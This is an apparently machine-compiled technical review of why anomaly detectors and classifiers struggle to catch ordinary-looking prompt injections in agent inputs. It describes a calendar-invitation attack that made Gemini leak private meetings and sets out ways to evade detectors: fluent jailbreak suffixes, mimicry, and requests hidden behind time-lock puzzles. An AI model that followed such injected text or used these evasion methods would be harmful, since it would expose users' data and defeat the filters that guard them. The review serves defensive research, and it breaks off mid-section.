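# Limits of anomaly detection as a defense against prompt injection in agent inputs

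## What an agent reads and how detectors screen it

An AI agent is a language model that reads outside content and acts through tools such as email, files or a browser. Strangers write much of that content. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in an email, a web page or a file to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. A hijacked agent can leak private messages or move money. Developers try to prevent this by training models to ignore instructions in outside content, restricting what the tools can do, asking users to confirm risky actions, and screening incoming content before the model acts on it.

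A detector screens an agent's inputs by scoring each one and flagging likely injections. Many detectors rely on injections looking different from ordinary data. This difference is least reliable for an ordinary-looking injection, whose wording, format and topic resemble the benign content around it.

### One invitation, step by step

A user might ask an assistant with access to their calendar to summarize a meeting invitation from someone outside the company. The invitation's description contains an agenda, a dial-in link and, in the same businesslike tone, a request to copy the user's other meetings that week into a new event that the sender can open. A person skimming the description might mistake the request for a clumsy note to a secretary.

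SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes a close real-world counterpart to the example. The security firm Miggo planted a request in an event description and sent the invitation to a user of Gemini, Google's assistant. When the user asked about the day's schedule, Gemini copied a summary of private meetings into a new event that the attacker could read. Miggo called the planted text "plausible as a user request". Google confirmed and fixed the flaw. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) had already attacked Gemini through invitations, emails and shared documents in *Invitation Is All You Need!*.

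How does a sentence in a calendar come to steer a model? Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, trace the path. The user types a request. The model responds by writing a call to the calendar tool, and the surrounding software executes it. The software then puts whatever the tool returns into the model's context, meaning all the text from which the model produces its next output. In slightly simplified notation, that output is

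y = M(combine(u, d, a))

where M is the model, u the user's request, d the private data already in the context and a the attacker's text. The attacker controls only a. They do not know d, and can at best guess u, though "summarize my invitations" is an easy guess. The trouble lies in the combining step, which joins everything into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

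Developers use special tags to mark one stretch of text as the user's words and another as tool output. But Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, point out that the same layers of the model process the whole sequence, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. The tags are one cue among others, and wording is a strong competing cue. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, so a request phrased like a user's can take on a user's authority.

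*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with attacks that smuggle commands into database queries. Programmers can stop those attacks by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separate channel, since it only predicts the next token. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes an explicit separation of instructions and data as a safety feature that language models lack but that is standard in other areas of computing.

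A detector is meant to make up for this from outside the agent, by screening what a tool returns before the agent reads it. The calendar tool returns the invitation, the detector scores it, and the software acts on the score. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a deployed system that blocks the response if the detector flags all the retrieved items, leaves out the flagged items if it flags some, and answers as usual if it flags none. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes a system in which a lightweight detector screens every tool output and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower second check, such as another language model that reads the whole conversation. A false alarm leaves the user without a summary if the system blocks the response, but adds roughly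 a second of computing if the system runs a second check.

The detector also has to cope with the format of a calendar invitation, which the calendar tool returns as a structured record with the description set among field names, times and attendee addresses. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) stresses that this serialized output differs from the prompts and documents on which developers usually report a detector's accuracy.

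Kale and Vishwanath call text in a tool output an injection when it asks the agent for something other than what the user requested, so wording alone does not determine whether text is an injection. A line telling attendees to bring a laptop is an instruction, but it addresses human readers and is harmless. The added sentence in the invitation would be a legitimate detail of the task if the user had asked the assistant to share the week's meetings with the organizer. A detector that scores the invitation without the user's request therefore lacks some of the information needed to tell whether the sentence is an attack.

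### From score to decision

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. If the invitation scores 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, the detector flags it at a threshold of 0.5 but lets it through at 0.9. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more innocent text.

Operators can leave the threshold at a default value such as 0.5 or fit it to their own traffic. One of Kale and Vishwanath's settings is the score that flags 1% of an application's normal tool outputs. Choosing the threshold this way requires no examples of attacks.

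The usual measures are easiest to understand through an example with invented counts. A system receives 1,000 invitations, each with a request for a summary, and withholds any that the detector flags.

| | Invitations with an injection | Invitations without one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 950 |
| Flagged and withheld | 40 | 19 |
| Passed to the agent | 10 | 931 |
| Agent carried out the injected task | 6 | – |
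| Agent completed the user's task and nothing else | 4 | 855 |

The base rate is the share of all inputs that contain an injection, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of injections that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. When the base rate is far lower than 5%, false alarms can outnumber correct detections even for a good detector.

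Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the injected task despite the defense. In the table, that is 6 of 50 cases, or 12%. The detector missed ten injections and the agent obeyed six of them, so the rate depends on both the detector's misses and the agent's resistance. A more resistant agent behind the same detector would lower the rate, even though the detector would catch no more injections.

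Utility is the share of legitimate user tasks that the agent completes. On the clean invitations, the agent completes 855 of 950 tasks, or 90%. False alarms cause 19 of the 95 failures, and the agent's ordinary mistakes cause the other 76.

Many papers also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen injection scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, a detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the threshold that keeps false alarms acceptable to the operator.

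### Models of normal text and models of known attacks

Anomaly detection flags inputs that are improbable under a model of normal inputs, without needing examples of attacks. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the formal version. Let p⁺(x) be the probability density of normal data. The set of anomalies is then

A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}

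with τ chosen so that normal data rarely fall into A. If the score is −log p⁺(x), low probability becomes a high score and the definition turns into the threshold rule above. Nobody knows the true p⁺ for calendar invitations, so the builder of a detector estimates it from a sample of past ones. The appeal of the approach is that attacks are rare and varied. As Ruff and colleagues note, labeled anomalies often do not exist, and those that do seldom cover every way of being anomalous.

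The sentence added to the invitation fits two kinds of anomaly in their review. A contextual anomaly is normal in general but odd in its setting, like a freezing day in the Amazon rainforest. A semantic anomaly differs from normal data in meaning but resembles it on the surface, as when a dog's fur makes its picture similar to a cat's, pixel by pixel. The added sentence uses words common in office mail, but the user never asked for any such thing. A model of how invitations are usually worded has little basis for assigning it a low probability.

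A trained classifier instead learns from labeled examples of both benign text and known injections, and its score indicates which group a new text resembles more. Google's deployed detectors are of this type. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company keeps them current. It collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports in a catalog, generates synthetic variants of each, and retrains the classifiers on the enlarged set. This improves coverage of attacks similar to those in the catalog but is likely to help less with an attack that resembles none of them.

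Network security has long made the same division between tools that match the signatures of known intrusions and tools that flag departures from normal traffic. Trained classifiers are more flexible than signature lists because they can generalize from their examples. But Kale and Vishwanath warn that a classifier learns whatever separates its positive and negative training examples, which may not be the property its builders had in mind. If the injections in the training set all make the tool output longer, the classifier may rely largely on length.

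Both methods therefore depend on the distribution of text they were built on, meaning which texts went into the sample and how often each kind occurs. An anomaly detector built on last year's invitations may flag harmless ones when the company adopts booking software with a strange template. Ruff and colleagues name such shifts in normal data as a standing problem. These shifts can also affect a trained classifier, which depends on its sample of attacks as well.

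Strictly speaking, only a detector that models normal inputs alone performs anomaly detection. A study of its limits still has to include trained classifiers, because an ordinary-looking injection is hard for both to detect. It resembles the normal sample, which lowers its anomaly score, and differs from known attacks, which lowers its classifier score. Some detectors also combine the two methods, using a trained classifier but setting its threshold from normal traffic, as an anomaly detector does.

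### What detectors measure

The oldest signal is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It suits anomaly detection because a string of random-looking characters generally has higher perplexity than a polite sentence about meetings.

Other detectors compare meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) defines the drift between two texts x and x′, with embeddings f(x) and f(x′), as one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

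drift(x, x′) = 1 − f(x)·f(x′) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖)

Here x′ is the clean counterpart of a prompt that contains an injection. A detector deployed to screen a stranger's invitation would have no clean counterpart available, so it would need a stand-in, such as typical past invitations.

A classifier score is the output of a trained classifier, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of these classifiers are small language models that process only the text.

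The remaining family of detectors measures the model's reaction to the text. While the agent processes the invitation, its internal activations change, and so does its attention, which determines how much each part of the context influences the next token. A detector can apply a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to the activations, or check whether attention has moved from the user's request toward the attacker's. Gupta and Tembey caution that these methods do not all track the same event. Some signals respond to an injection's presence and others to its influence, and an injection can be present without the agent following it. The signals also differ in timing, and one that needs part of the agent's response comes too late to stop the response from starting.

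### Which attacks an experiment covers

Much of the evidence on detectors comes from tests on jailbreaks, which are a different attack from prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's developer, typically to obtain harmful content, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user. Shi and colleagues instead class jailbreaks as a form of direct prompt injection, in which the user types the malicious text, and use "indirect" only for malicious text that arrives in retrieved data. Agents that read invitations face the indirect kind.

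Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ greatly as detection problems. Jailbreaks tend to concern forbidden subjects, and the benign text around them consists of chat requests. The injected sentence in the invitation is about meetings, like the sentences around it. Shi and colleagues observe that even a perfectly safe model could follow an injected instruction, because the instruction need not violate a content policy. Results on jailbreaks should therefore be applied to injections only with care.

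Experiments also differ in how hard the attacker tries. A static attack uses a fixed injection text or template, written without regard to the defense under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker submits a version, observes how the defended system responds, changes the wording and tries again. Nasr and colleagues describe several levels of access for such an attacker, including full knowledge of the target model's internals, access to its numerical scores, and access to only its final output.

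Each paper's use of "adaptive" needs checking, because an attack can adapt to the agent without adapting to the detector. Gupta and Tembey, for example, strengthened some of their attacks against the target models, but the attacker never received the detectors' scores. Whether an attack is adaptive also doesn't determine how ordinary it looks. An attacker can write an inconspicuous sentence without any feedback, and an adaptive attack may look very odd to a human reader.

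Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks for testing injections and defenses (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024). Its first version has 97 user tasks across four environments (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking). One task, nearly the same as the calendar example, asks the agent to count the user's appointments on a given day and summarize their descriptions. The benchmark pairs user tasks with attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address, to give 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

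In AgentDojo, placeholders in the simulated emails, files and events mark where the attacker's text goes. After each run, fixed program code checks the state of the environment to determine whether the money moved or the email went out, so no language model has to judge the outcome. AgentDojo reports the attack success rate, utility without attacks and utility under attack as separate figures. Debenedetti and colleagues designed it so that researchers could add adaptive attacks, because they considered it extremely easy to build a defense against any single fixed attack. But it also comes with a few ready-made attack templates, and a study that uses only those is a static test.

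## What mathematics says about detecting text that looks normal

Probability theory alone sets some limits on detectors, no matter what they measure or how much data their builders collect. These limits depend on how much inputs with injections overlap with inputs without them.

### A ceiling on every detector

Let P be the distribution of benign inputs and Q the distribution of inputs that contain an injection. At a fixed threshold, a detector flags a set F of possible texts and passes the rest. Its false positive rate is P(F), the probability that a benign input falls in F, and its detection rate is Q(F).

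The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that any set of texts can show:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets S of |Q(S) − P(S)|

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no text in common. Since F is one of the sets S, the difference at F cannot exceed the maximum:

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the total variation distance between normal inputs and injections is 0.05 and the operator tolerates a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 6% of injections. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a distance of at least 0.89.

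An invented example with only three kinds of invitation shows where the ceiling comes from.

| Wording of the invitation | Share of benign invitations | Share of invitations with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 70% | 66% |
| Slightly unusual | 29% | 28% |
| Very unusual | 1% | 6% |

A detector that flags only the very unusual invitations has a detection rate of 6% and a false positive rate of 1%. The difference of 5 points is the total variation distance. Flagging the slightly unusual ones as well raises the detection rate to 34%, but it also raises the false positive rate to 30%. The best rule, called a likelihood-ratio test, flags texts that are more probable under Q than under P. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this test reaches the bound exactly.

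Their subject was a different one, telling AI-written text from human writing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) had used the bound to argue that better language models let a writer shrink the distance until detection fails. In terms of the AUROC, the limit is

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

which comes to 0.549 at a distance of 0.05, barely above chance. The mathematics does not depend on what P and Q stand for, so it applies to injections too. Distances measured on AI-written text do not carry over, because an injection has to get something done, while an AI-written essay only has to read like an essay.

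*ReasoningBomb* (2026) applies the same bound to prompts that trap a reasoning model in excessively long computation. With equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, or 47.5% when TV is 0.05. The paper also concludes that detection errors vanish when the Kullback–Leibler divergence is large, which is not true in general. Suppose 99 in 100 injections follow exactly the same distribution as benign text, and the other one is a string that never occurs in benign text. The divergence is then infinite, but no detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than one percentage point.

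An anomaly detector can perform far below the ceiling, because the likelihood-ratio test needs both P and Q and an anomaly detector has only an estimate of P. For example, if a million different invitations are equally common in benign mail and an attacker always picks from 1,000 of them that suit the attack, the distance between P and Q is 0.999. A detector with the list of 1,000 would catch every injection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An anomaly detector gives all million the same score, so it flags all of them or none. Reducing each text to a single number, such as its perplexity, can also lower the ceiling, because two distributions of scores are never farther apart than the distributions of the texts.

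### Many inputs from one campaign

The ceiling rises when a detector can examine many inputs before deciding. Chakraborty and colleagues consider a batch of n independent texts that come either all from P or all from Q. As long as P and Q differ at all, the distance between the two kinds of batch approaches 1 exponentially fast:

TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) = 1 − exp(−nC + o(n))

Here C is the Chernoff information, a positive number that grows with the difference between P and Q, and o(n) is a term that becomes negligible relative to n. They estimate that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² texts, which is 400 at a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05.

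In the example with three kinds of invitation, injections are easier to detect in batches than one at a time. Flagging each very unusual invitation catches 6% of injections at a false positive rate of 1%. A batch of 100 invitations that all contain injections therefore has about six very unusual ones, compared with about one in a batch of 100 benign invitations. A rule that flags any batch with at least five very unusual invitations catches 72% of the injected batches and wrongly flags only 0.3% of the benign ones.

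Such batches are hard to assemble. An attacker may send one invitation each to many users, and only a company that handles mail for all of them, such as a large email provider, could collect the messages and would still have to know which ones belong together. If only a tenth of the messages in a batch carry an injection, the distance per message falls from 0.05 to 0.005 and the estimated number of messages needed rises from 400 to 40,000. The first invitation may already have caused harm by then. Many detectors are also not designed to pool evidence. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, evaluates classifiers that receive one input string at a time and keep no record of earlier ones.

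Real campaigns also violate the independence assumption, which can help the defender. Messages that share a link, an address or a phrase are easier to connect than independent texts.

### The same sentence under two requests

The calculations so far treat each text as either benign or an injection, but the sentence about copying the week's meetings can be either, depending on what the user asked for. Suppose 100 invitations contain it, 70 legitimately and 30 as an injection. A detector that receives only the text must treat all 100 alike, so it either raises 70 false alarms or misses 30 injections.

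In general, let η(x) be the probability that an input with text x is an injection. The lowest error rate that any text-only detector can reach is the average over all inputs of

min(η(x), 1 − η(x))

More training data would make the estimate of the 70–30 split more precise, but the detector still could not tell which group an invitation belongs to. It could do so only with more information, above all the user's request.

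Detectors make errors of this kind in practice. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) examined a sample of a detector's mistakes in predicting which attacks on an email agent would fully succeed. Missed attacks made up 44% of the sample, and many of them resembled meeting confirmations in normal scheduling exchanges. The detector also raised false alarms on NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. Benign technical instructions accounted for 30% of these false alarms, and discussions of security or platforms for 26%. A better text-only detector might avoid some of these errors, so the figures do not show how many are unavoidable for any detector that sees only the text.

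*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a detector that uses the user's request and the surrounding text to score each sentence separately. The detector computes two embeddings for each sentence. The first represents the sentence alone. The second captures what the sentence adds in its context. To compute it, the detector embeds the request together with the whole document, then subtracts the embedding of the same text without the sentence. A small classifier turns the two embeddings into a score.

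They then removed each kind of context in turn and tested an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. This made little difference on AgentDojo, where no measure changed by more than 6.6 percentage points. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more complex tasks, removing the user's request lowered utility without attacks from 36.7% to 28.3% and raised the success rate of static attacks from 3.5% to 7.9%. Removing the surrounding text cut utility to 16.7%, because the detector deleted too many harmless sentences. Results from AgentDojo alone would therefore understate the value of context.

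Even the full context may not show whether the user authorized an action. Suppose a user tells the assistant to do whatever a meeting's organizer needs, and the invitation includes an instruction to copy a week of private meetings. Whether the user authorized the copying depends on what they would have agreed to, which can't be determined from the request or the invitation.

### Attacks that imitate normal behavior

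Computer security has an older version of this problem. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studies pH, a program that looks for intruders on a single computer. pH monitors system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file. It learns which short sequences of calls occur in normal operation and treats unfamiliar sequences as signs of an attack.

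Wagner and Soto describe evasion with two sets. A contains every sequence of calls that pH accepts without an alarm, and M contains every sequence that achieves the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

For pH, software can compute this overlap in less than a second. Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of normal traffic at a file server and chose a published attack on the server that pH had detected. Their search could pad the attack with calls that have no effect, since nearly every system call can serve as padding. The search still found no overlap, because three of the calls in the attack never occurred in normal operation.

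Wagner and Soto then changed the attack to add a hidden administrator account instead of opening an interactive session for the intruder. The new version needed only calls that the server made anyway. This time the search found a sequence of more than 130 calls, eight of which carried out the attack, that would raise no alarm. They checked the sequence against the database of normal behavior but never ran the attack on a protected machine, and they tested only one attack on one server.

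An attacker writing an injection can likewise change the goal. A request to send a password to a stranger would stand out in an invitation, but a request to add a guest to the event would not, and it may expose much of the same information. pH also ignored the arguments of system calls, so opening a harmless library file looked the same as opening the password file. A detector that has learned how invitations are usually worded may similarly fail to distinguish one email address from another, although the address determines who receives the data.

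Wagner and Soto advise defenders to keep the model of normal behavior as small and precise as possible. Such a model is easier to build for a file server with a narrow job than for an inbox, where strangers can write about anything.

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) asks why anomaly detection was so rare in working network defenses after years of research. It argues that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to its training data than at recognizing something new. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, so harmless anomalies are common, and errors do more harm than in fields such as product recommendation. An agent's inbox has the same problems, and an attacker can also write fluent, relevant prose with almost no effort.

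### What near-perfect detection would imply

Adversarial examples are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten proposed detectors and showed how to bypass them. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a good detector would also yield a good classifier. This result offers a way to judge whether a reported detection rate is believable.

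Suppose a detector accepts the original image and labels it correctly. Suppose also that, for any alteration up to a distance ε, it either flags the result or still labels it correctly. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that gives the right label for any alteration up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it raises no flag, use its label.
2. If it raises a flag, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector does not flag, and use the label of that image.

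The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 of the input. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector's labels for unflagged images are correct. The search is far too slow for practical use, but it needs no additional training data.

Tramèr applied this result to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's figures implied 75% accuracy on altered images, compared with 30% for the best existing classifier. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks.

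The theorem does not apply directly to prompt injection. It requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and it requires that small edits leave the correct label unchanged. Adding one malicious sentence to an invitation is a small edit, but it changes the correct label from benign to injection.

If a small detector could pick out every sentence that makes a request the user did not authorize, software could delete those sentences before any agent read them. This would provide the separation of instructions from data that Zverev and colleagues say language models lack. Anyone who reports near-perfect detection of ordinary-looking injections is therefore in effect claiming to have solved that problem, and should have evidence strong enough to support that claim.

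### Filters weaker than the model they protect

The total variation bound allows a detector unlimited computing time, but a real detector has to use little. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that use much less computation than the model they protect.

Their theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set number of computing steps to solve, and the steps must follow one another, so extra machines do not help. The standard candidate is to compute

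r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring a number r t times and keeping the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that everyone else must perform the t squarings one by one.

In its informal version, the theorem starts from any source G of innocent prompts with enough variety. There then exist an adversarial source G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ with two properties:

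- Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish prompts from G′ from prompts from G.

The proof relies on hiding a message in the random choices that go into a text. If "Hi" and "Hello" are equally likely openings, choosing between them can convey one bit. G′ encrypts a harmful request so that decrypting it requires solving a time-lock puzzle. It then uses the random-looking encrypted bits wherever G would have chosen at random, so the text reads like an innocent prompt. M′ recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The total variation distance between G and G′ is close to 1, since M′ can tell their outputs apart, but a filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot make use of the difference.

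Many deployed detectors are much smaller than the agent's model, so they fit the theorem's description of a filter. Most of the theorem's other conditions do not match a deployed agent. Ball and colleagues prove that a model like M′ exists but concede that it may show "contrived behavior". Nobody has shown that ordinary models decode hidden bits and solve puzzles in this way. The theorem also concerns harmful prompts, whereas an injected request to copy a calendar is harmful only because the user did not make it. A short calendar record may offer too few random choices to hide a message in. The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not apply to detectors that read the model's activations.

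Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have foreshadowed real attacks before. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical edge case. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee that an external filter that uses little compute can protect every model. A guarantee for a particular agent would have to rest on facts about that agent's model, for instance that it does not act on instructions the filter cannot decode.

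### An injection still has to work

The main counterargument to all these limits is that an attacker cannot choose Q freely. The injected text has to change what the agent does, which restricts how ordinary it can be. An invitation that is ordinary in every respect would pass any detector, but the agent would only summarize it.

The total variation bound makes this precise if the agent itself plays the part of the detector and "flags" an input by doing something that the user did not request. The same inequality then gives

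attack success rate ≤ rate of unrequested actions on benign inputs + TV(P, Q)

where P and Q now cover everything the agent receives, including the user's request. If the agent takes an unrequested action on 1% of benign inputs and the distance is 0.05, injections can succeed at most 6% of the time. An attack that works half the time requires a distance of at least 0.49.

An effective injection therefore always leaves a statistical trace, but a given detector may be unable to find it. The trace can lie in the mismatch between the request and the invitation, which a text-only detector cannot access. Finding the trace may also take about as much computing as running the agent, which Ball and colleagues exploit.

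Some direct evidence suggests that inconspicuous injections are weaker. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, compared malicious instructions presented alone with the same kind of instructions embedded in benign text related to the task. Embedding made the attack more covert but often weakened it. However, the comparison varied the surrounding text, and an attacker can also vary the wording of the instruction.

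Other evidence suggests that ordinary wording need not make an attack much less effective. Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion implies that a model may be more likely to follow a request phrased like a user's than a crude command. The calendar attack on Gemini worked with text that its discoverers said could plausibly be a user request. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three trained classifiers gave scores near zero to benign-worded instructions inside a document.

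How many injections succeed depends on whether the ones that look ordinary to the detector are also the ones that work, so measuring evasion and effectiveness separately is not enough. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 injections, and the agent would obey 10 of the 100 if it received them all. Multiplying the 10% miss rate by the 10% obedience rate suggests one successful attack. But the actual number could be anywhere from zero, if the detector flags all ten that work, to ten, if those are the ten it misses.

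Many experiments measure whether an attack evades detection or whether it influences the agent, but not both. *PIDS-Bench* counts an attack as successful if it evades the detector, whether or not it would have influenced an agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that scored attacks by their effect on the agent, without testing whether a detector would have flagged them. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025, and successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts.

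Liu and colleagues tested their detector with an automated attacker that rewrote each injection over six rounds, using the results of earlier attempts against the defended agent. About 8% of the attacks on AgentDojo got past the detector and succeeded. Even a low success rate is useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If 2% of ordinary-looking injections both pass the detector and work, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success.

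The size of the overlap also varies between deployments. A lower threshold shrinks the set of texts that pass, and a more resistant model shrinks the set that work. Adding a tool can enlarge the second set, because attackers can then request more actions. The overlap also depends on the attacker's goal. In the competition, every harmful action was related to what the agent was already doing, such as marking an important email as read while sorting the inbox. Dziemian and colleagues left it to future work to test how success changes as the attacker's goal moves further from the user's task.

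## Experiments on filters that flag improbable text

Perplexity filters are anomaly detectors in the strict sense. Researchers have tested them since 2023, mostly on jailbreaks. Of the tests described below, those on Gemini and on document search involve prompt injection.

### Scoring a whole text or a short stretch of it

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. For a text x of n tokens, perplexity is

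PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. The value depends on the model that computes it, so perplexities from different studies are not comparable.

A windowed filter averages over short stretches instead of the whole text. The version in Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, slides a window of W tokens along the text, one token at a time, and keeps the highest value:

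MaxPPL_W(x) = max over s of exp( −(1/W) Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ), with t running from s to s + W − 1

Suppose an invitation has 200 tokens. The model assigns a probability of 1/20 to each of 190 tokens and 1/10,000 to each of the other 10, which form a random-looking passage.

- Whole text: exp((190 × ln 20 + 10 × ln 10,000) / 200) ≈ 27
- The 10-token window that covers the passage: 10,000

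The whole text would score 20 without the passage, and many harmless invitations would score 27, so the passage is hard to detect from the average but stands out in the window. Sliding the window also matters because, if a filter cuts the text into fixed chunks and the passage is split evenly between two of them, each chunk scores only √(20 × 10,000) ≈ 447.

Windows make false alarms more likely, because any one of the 191 in this invitation can raise one. Shi and colleagues point out that code, web addresses and formulas naturally have high perplexity, and many invitations contain a dial-in link. The operator therefore has to set the threshold much higher for windows than for whole texts.

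If a polite request replaces the strange passage, and each of its tokens also has a probability of 1/20, both scores are exactly 20 and neither filter flags anything.

### From gibberish to fluent jailbreaks

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested whole-text and windowed filters against a jailbreak called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). GCG appends 20 tokens to a forbidden request and repeatedly swaps them for others that make the model more likely to comply. After 500 steps, the suffix is usually gibberish. Jain and colleagues set each filter's threshold at the highest score of any plain harmful request in their dataset, so that only the suffix could trigger the filter. Across five small open models, the windowed filter flagged every attack, and the whole-text filter missed 1% of attacks on one model.

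They then adapted the attack by having it minimize a weighted sum of two goals:

loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × perplexity loss

With α at 0.1, nearly all attacks passed the whole-text filter, but only about one in five passed the windowed one, and the suffix was hardly more effective than no suffix at all. Shortening the suffix to 10 tokens helped the attacker, with 52% of these attacks succeeding against the model and 32% passing a filter with a 10-token window. The two rates are separate, so the share of attacks that did both could be anywhere from 0 to 32%.

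The whole-text filter also flagged 6% of ordinary user instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. Even so, Jain and colleagues considered the result encouraging. Attackers had easily defeated similar detectors for images, but text is harder to optimize because it consists of discrete tokens. The researchers left open whether a better optimizer would change this.

*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented an attack designed to evade these filters. GCG revises a string of fixed length in any order, and changing an early word can spoil the sense of everything after it. AutoDAN instead writes from left to right, as a language model does, and scores each candidate for the next token on its probability in context and its contribution to the jailbreak. The jailbreak score largely decides the choice when many words would sound natural, but probability prevails when grammar allows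 only one.

On the open model Vicuna-7B, GCG's suffixes had an average perplexity of 287,884. A version of GCG with a perplexity penalty lowered this to 1,143. AutoDAN's suffixes averaged 12, far below the median of 126 for more than 20,000 real user prompts. Zhu and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 10% of those prompts. With this filter, GCG succeeded on none of the new harmful requests, the penalized version on 21% and AutoDAN on 88%.

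Lowering the threshold hardly helps, because a filter strict enough to flag text with a perplexity of 12 also flags nearly everything users write. The false positive rate had to exceed 90% before AutoDAN's success rate fell below 60%. A filter could instead flag text with unusually low perplexity, such as 12, but an attacker who knew the rule could probably give fluency less weight and aim for a perplexity in the middle of the normal range.

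Two years later, Mura and colleagues tested a filter with a sliding 10-token window, set to a false positive rate of 0.5%, on 159 forbidden requests and several kinds of jailbreak. On Vicuna-13B, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 90% to zero. It also cut the success rates of two attacks in which a language model rewrites the request in longer, fluent prose, from 66% and 70% to 19% and 15%. Fluent prose can evidently still contain a short stretch odd enough to flag. Their own attack, LatentBreak, replaces single words with near-synonyms and keeps the prompt short. Its success rate fell only from 75% to 67%, even though it is not designed to lower perplexity.

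### Stealing a passport number from Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on injections that steal data. In each test case, a user's conversation with Gemini already contains private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarize the latest email or a calendar invitation, which contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the text makes Gemini call a specific function with the correct contents, either to email the private information to the attacker's address or to write it into the description of the shared event.

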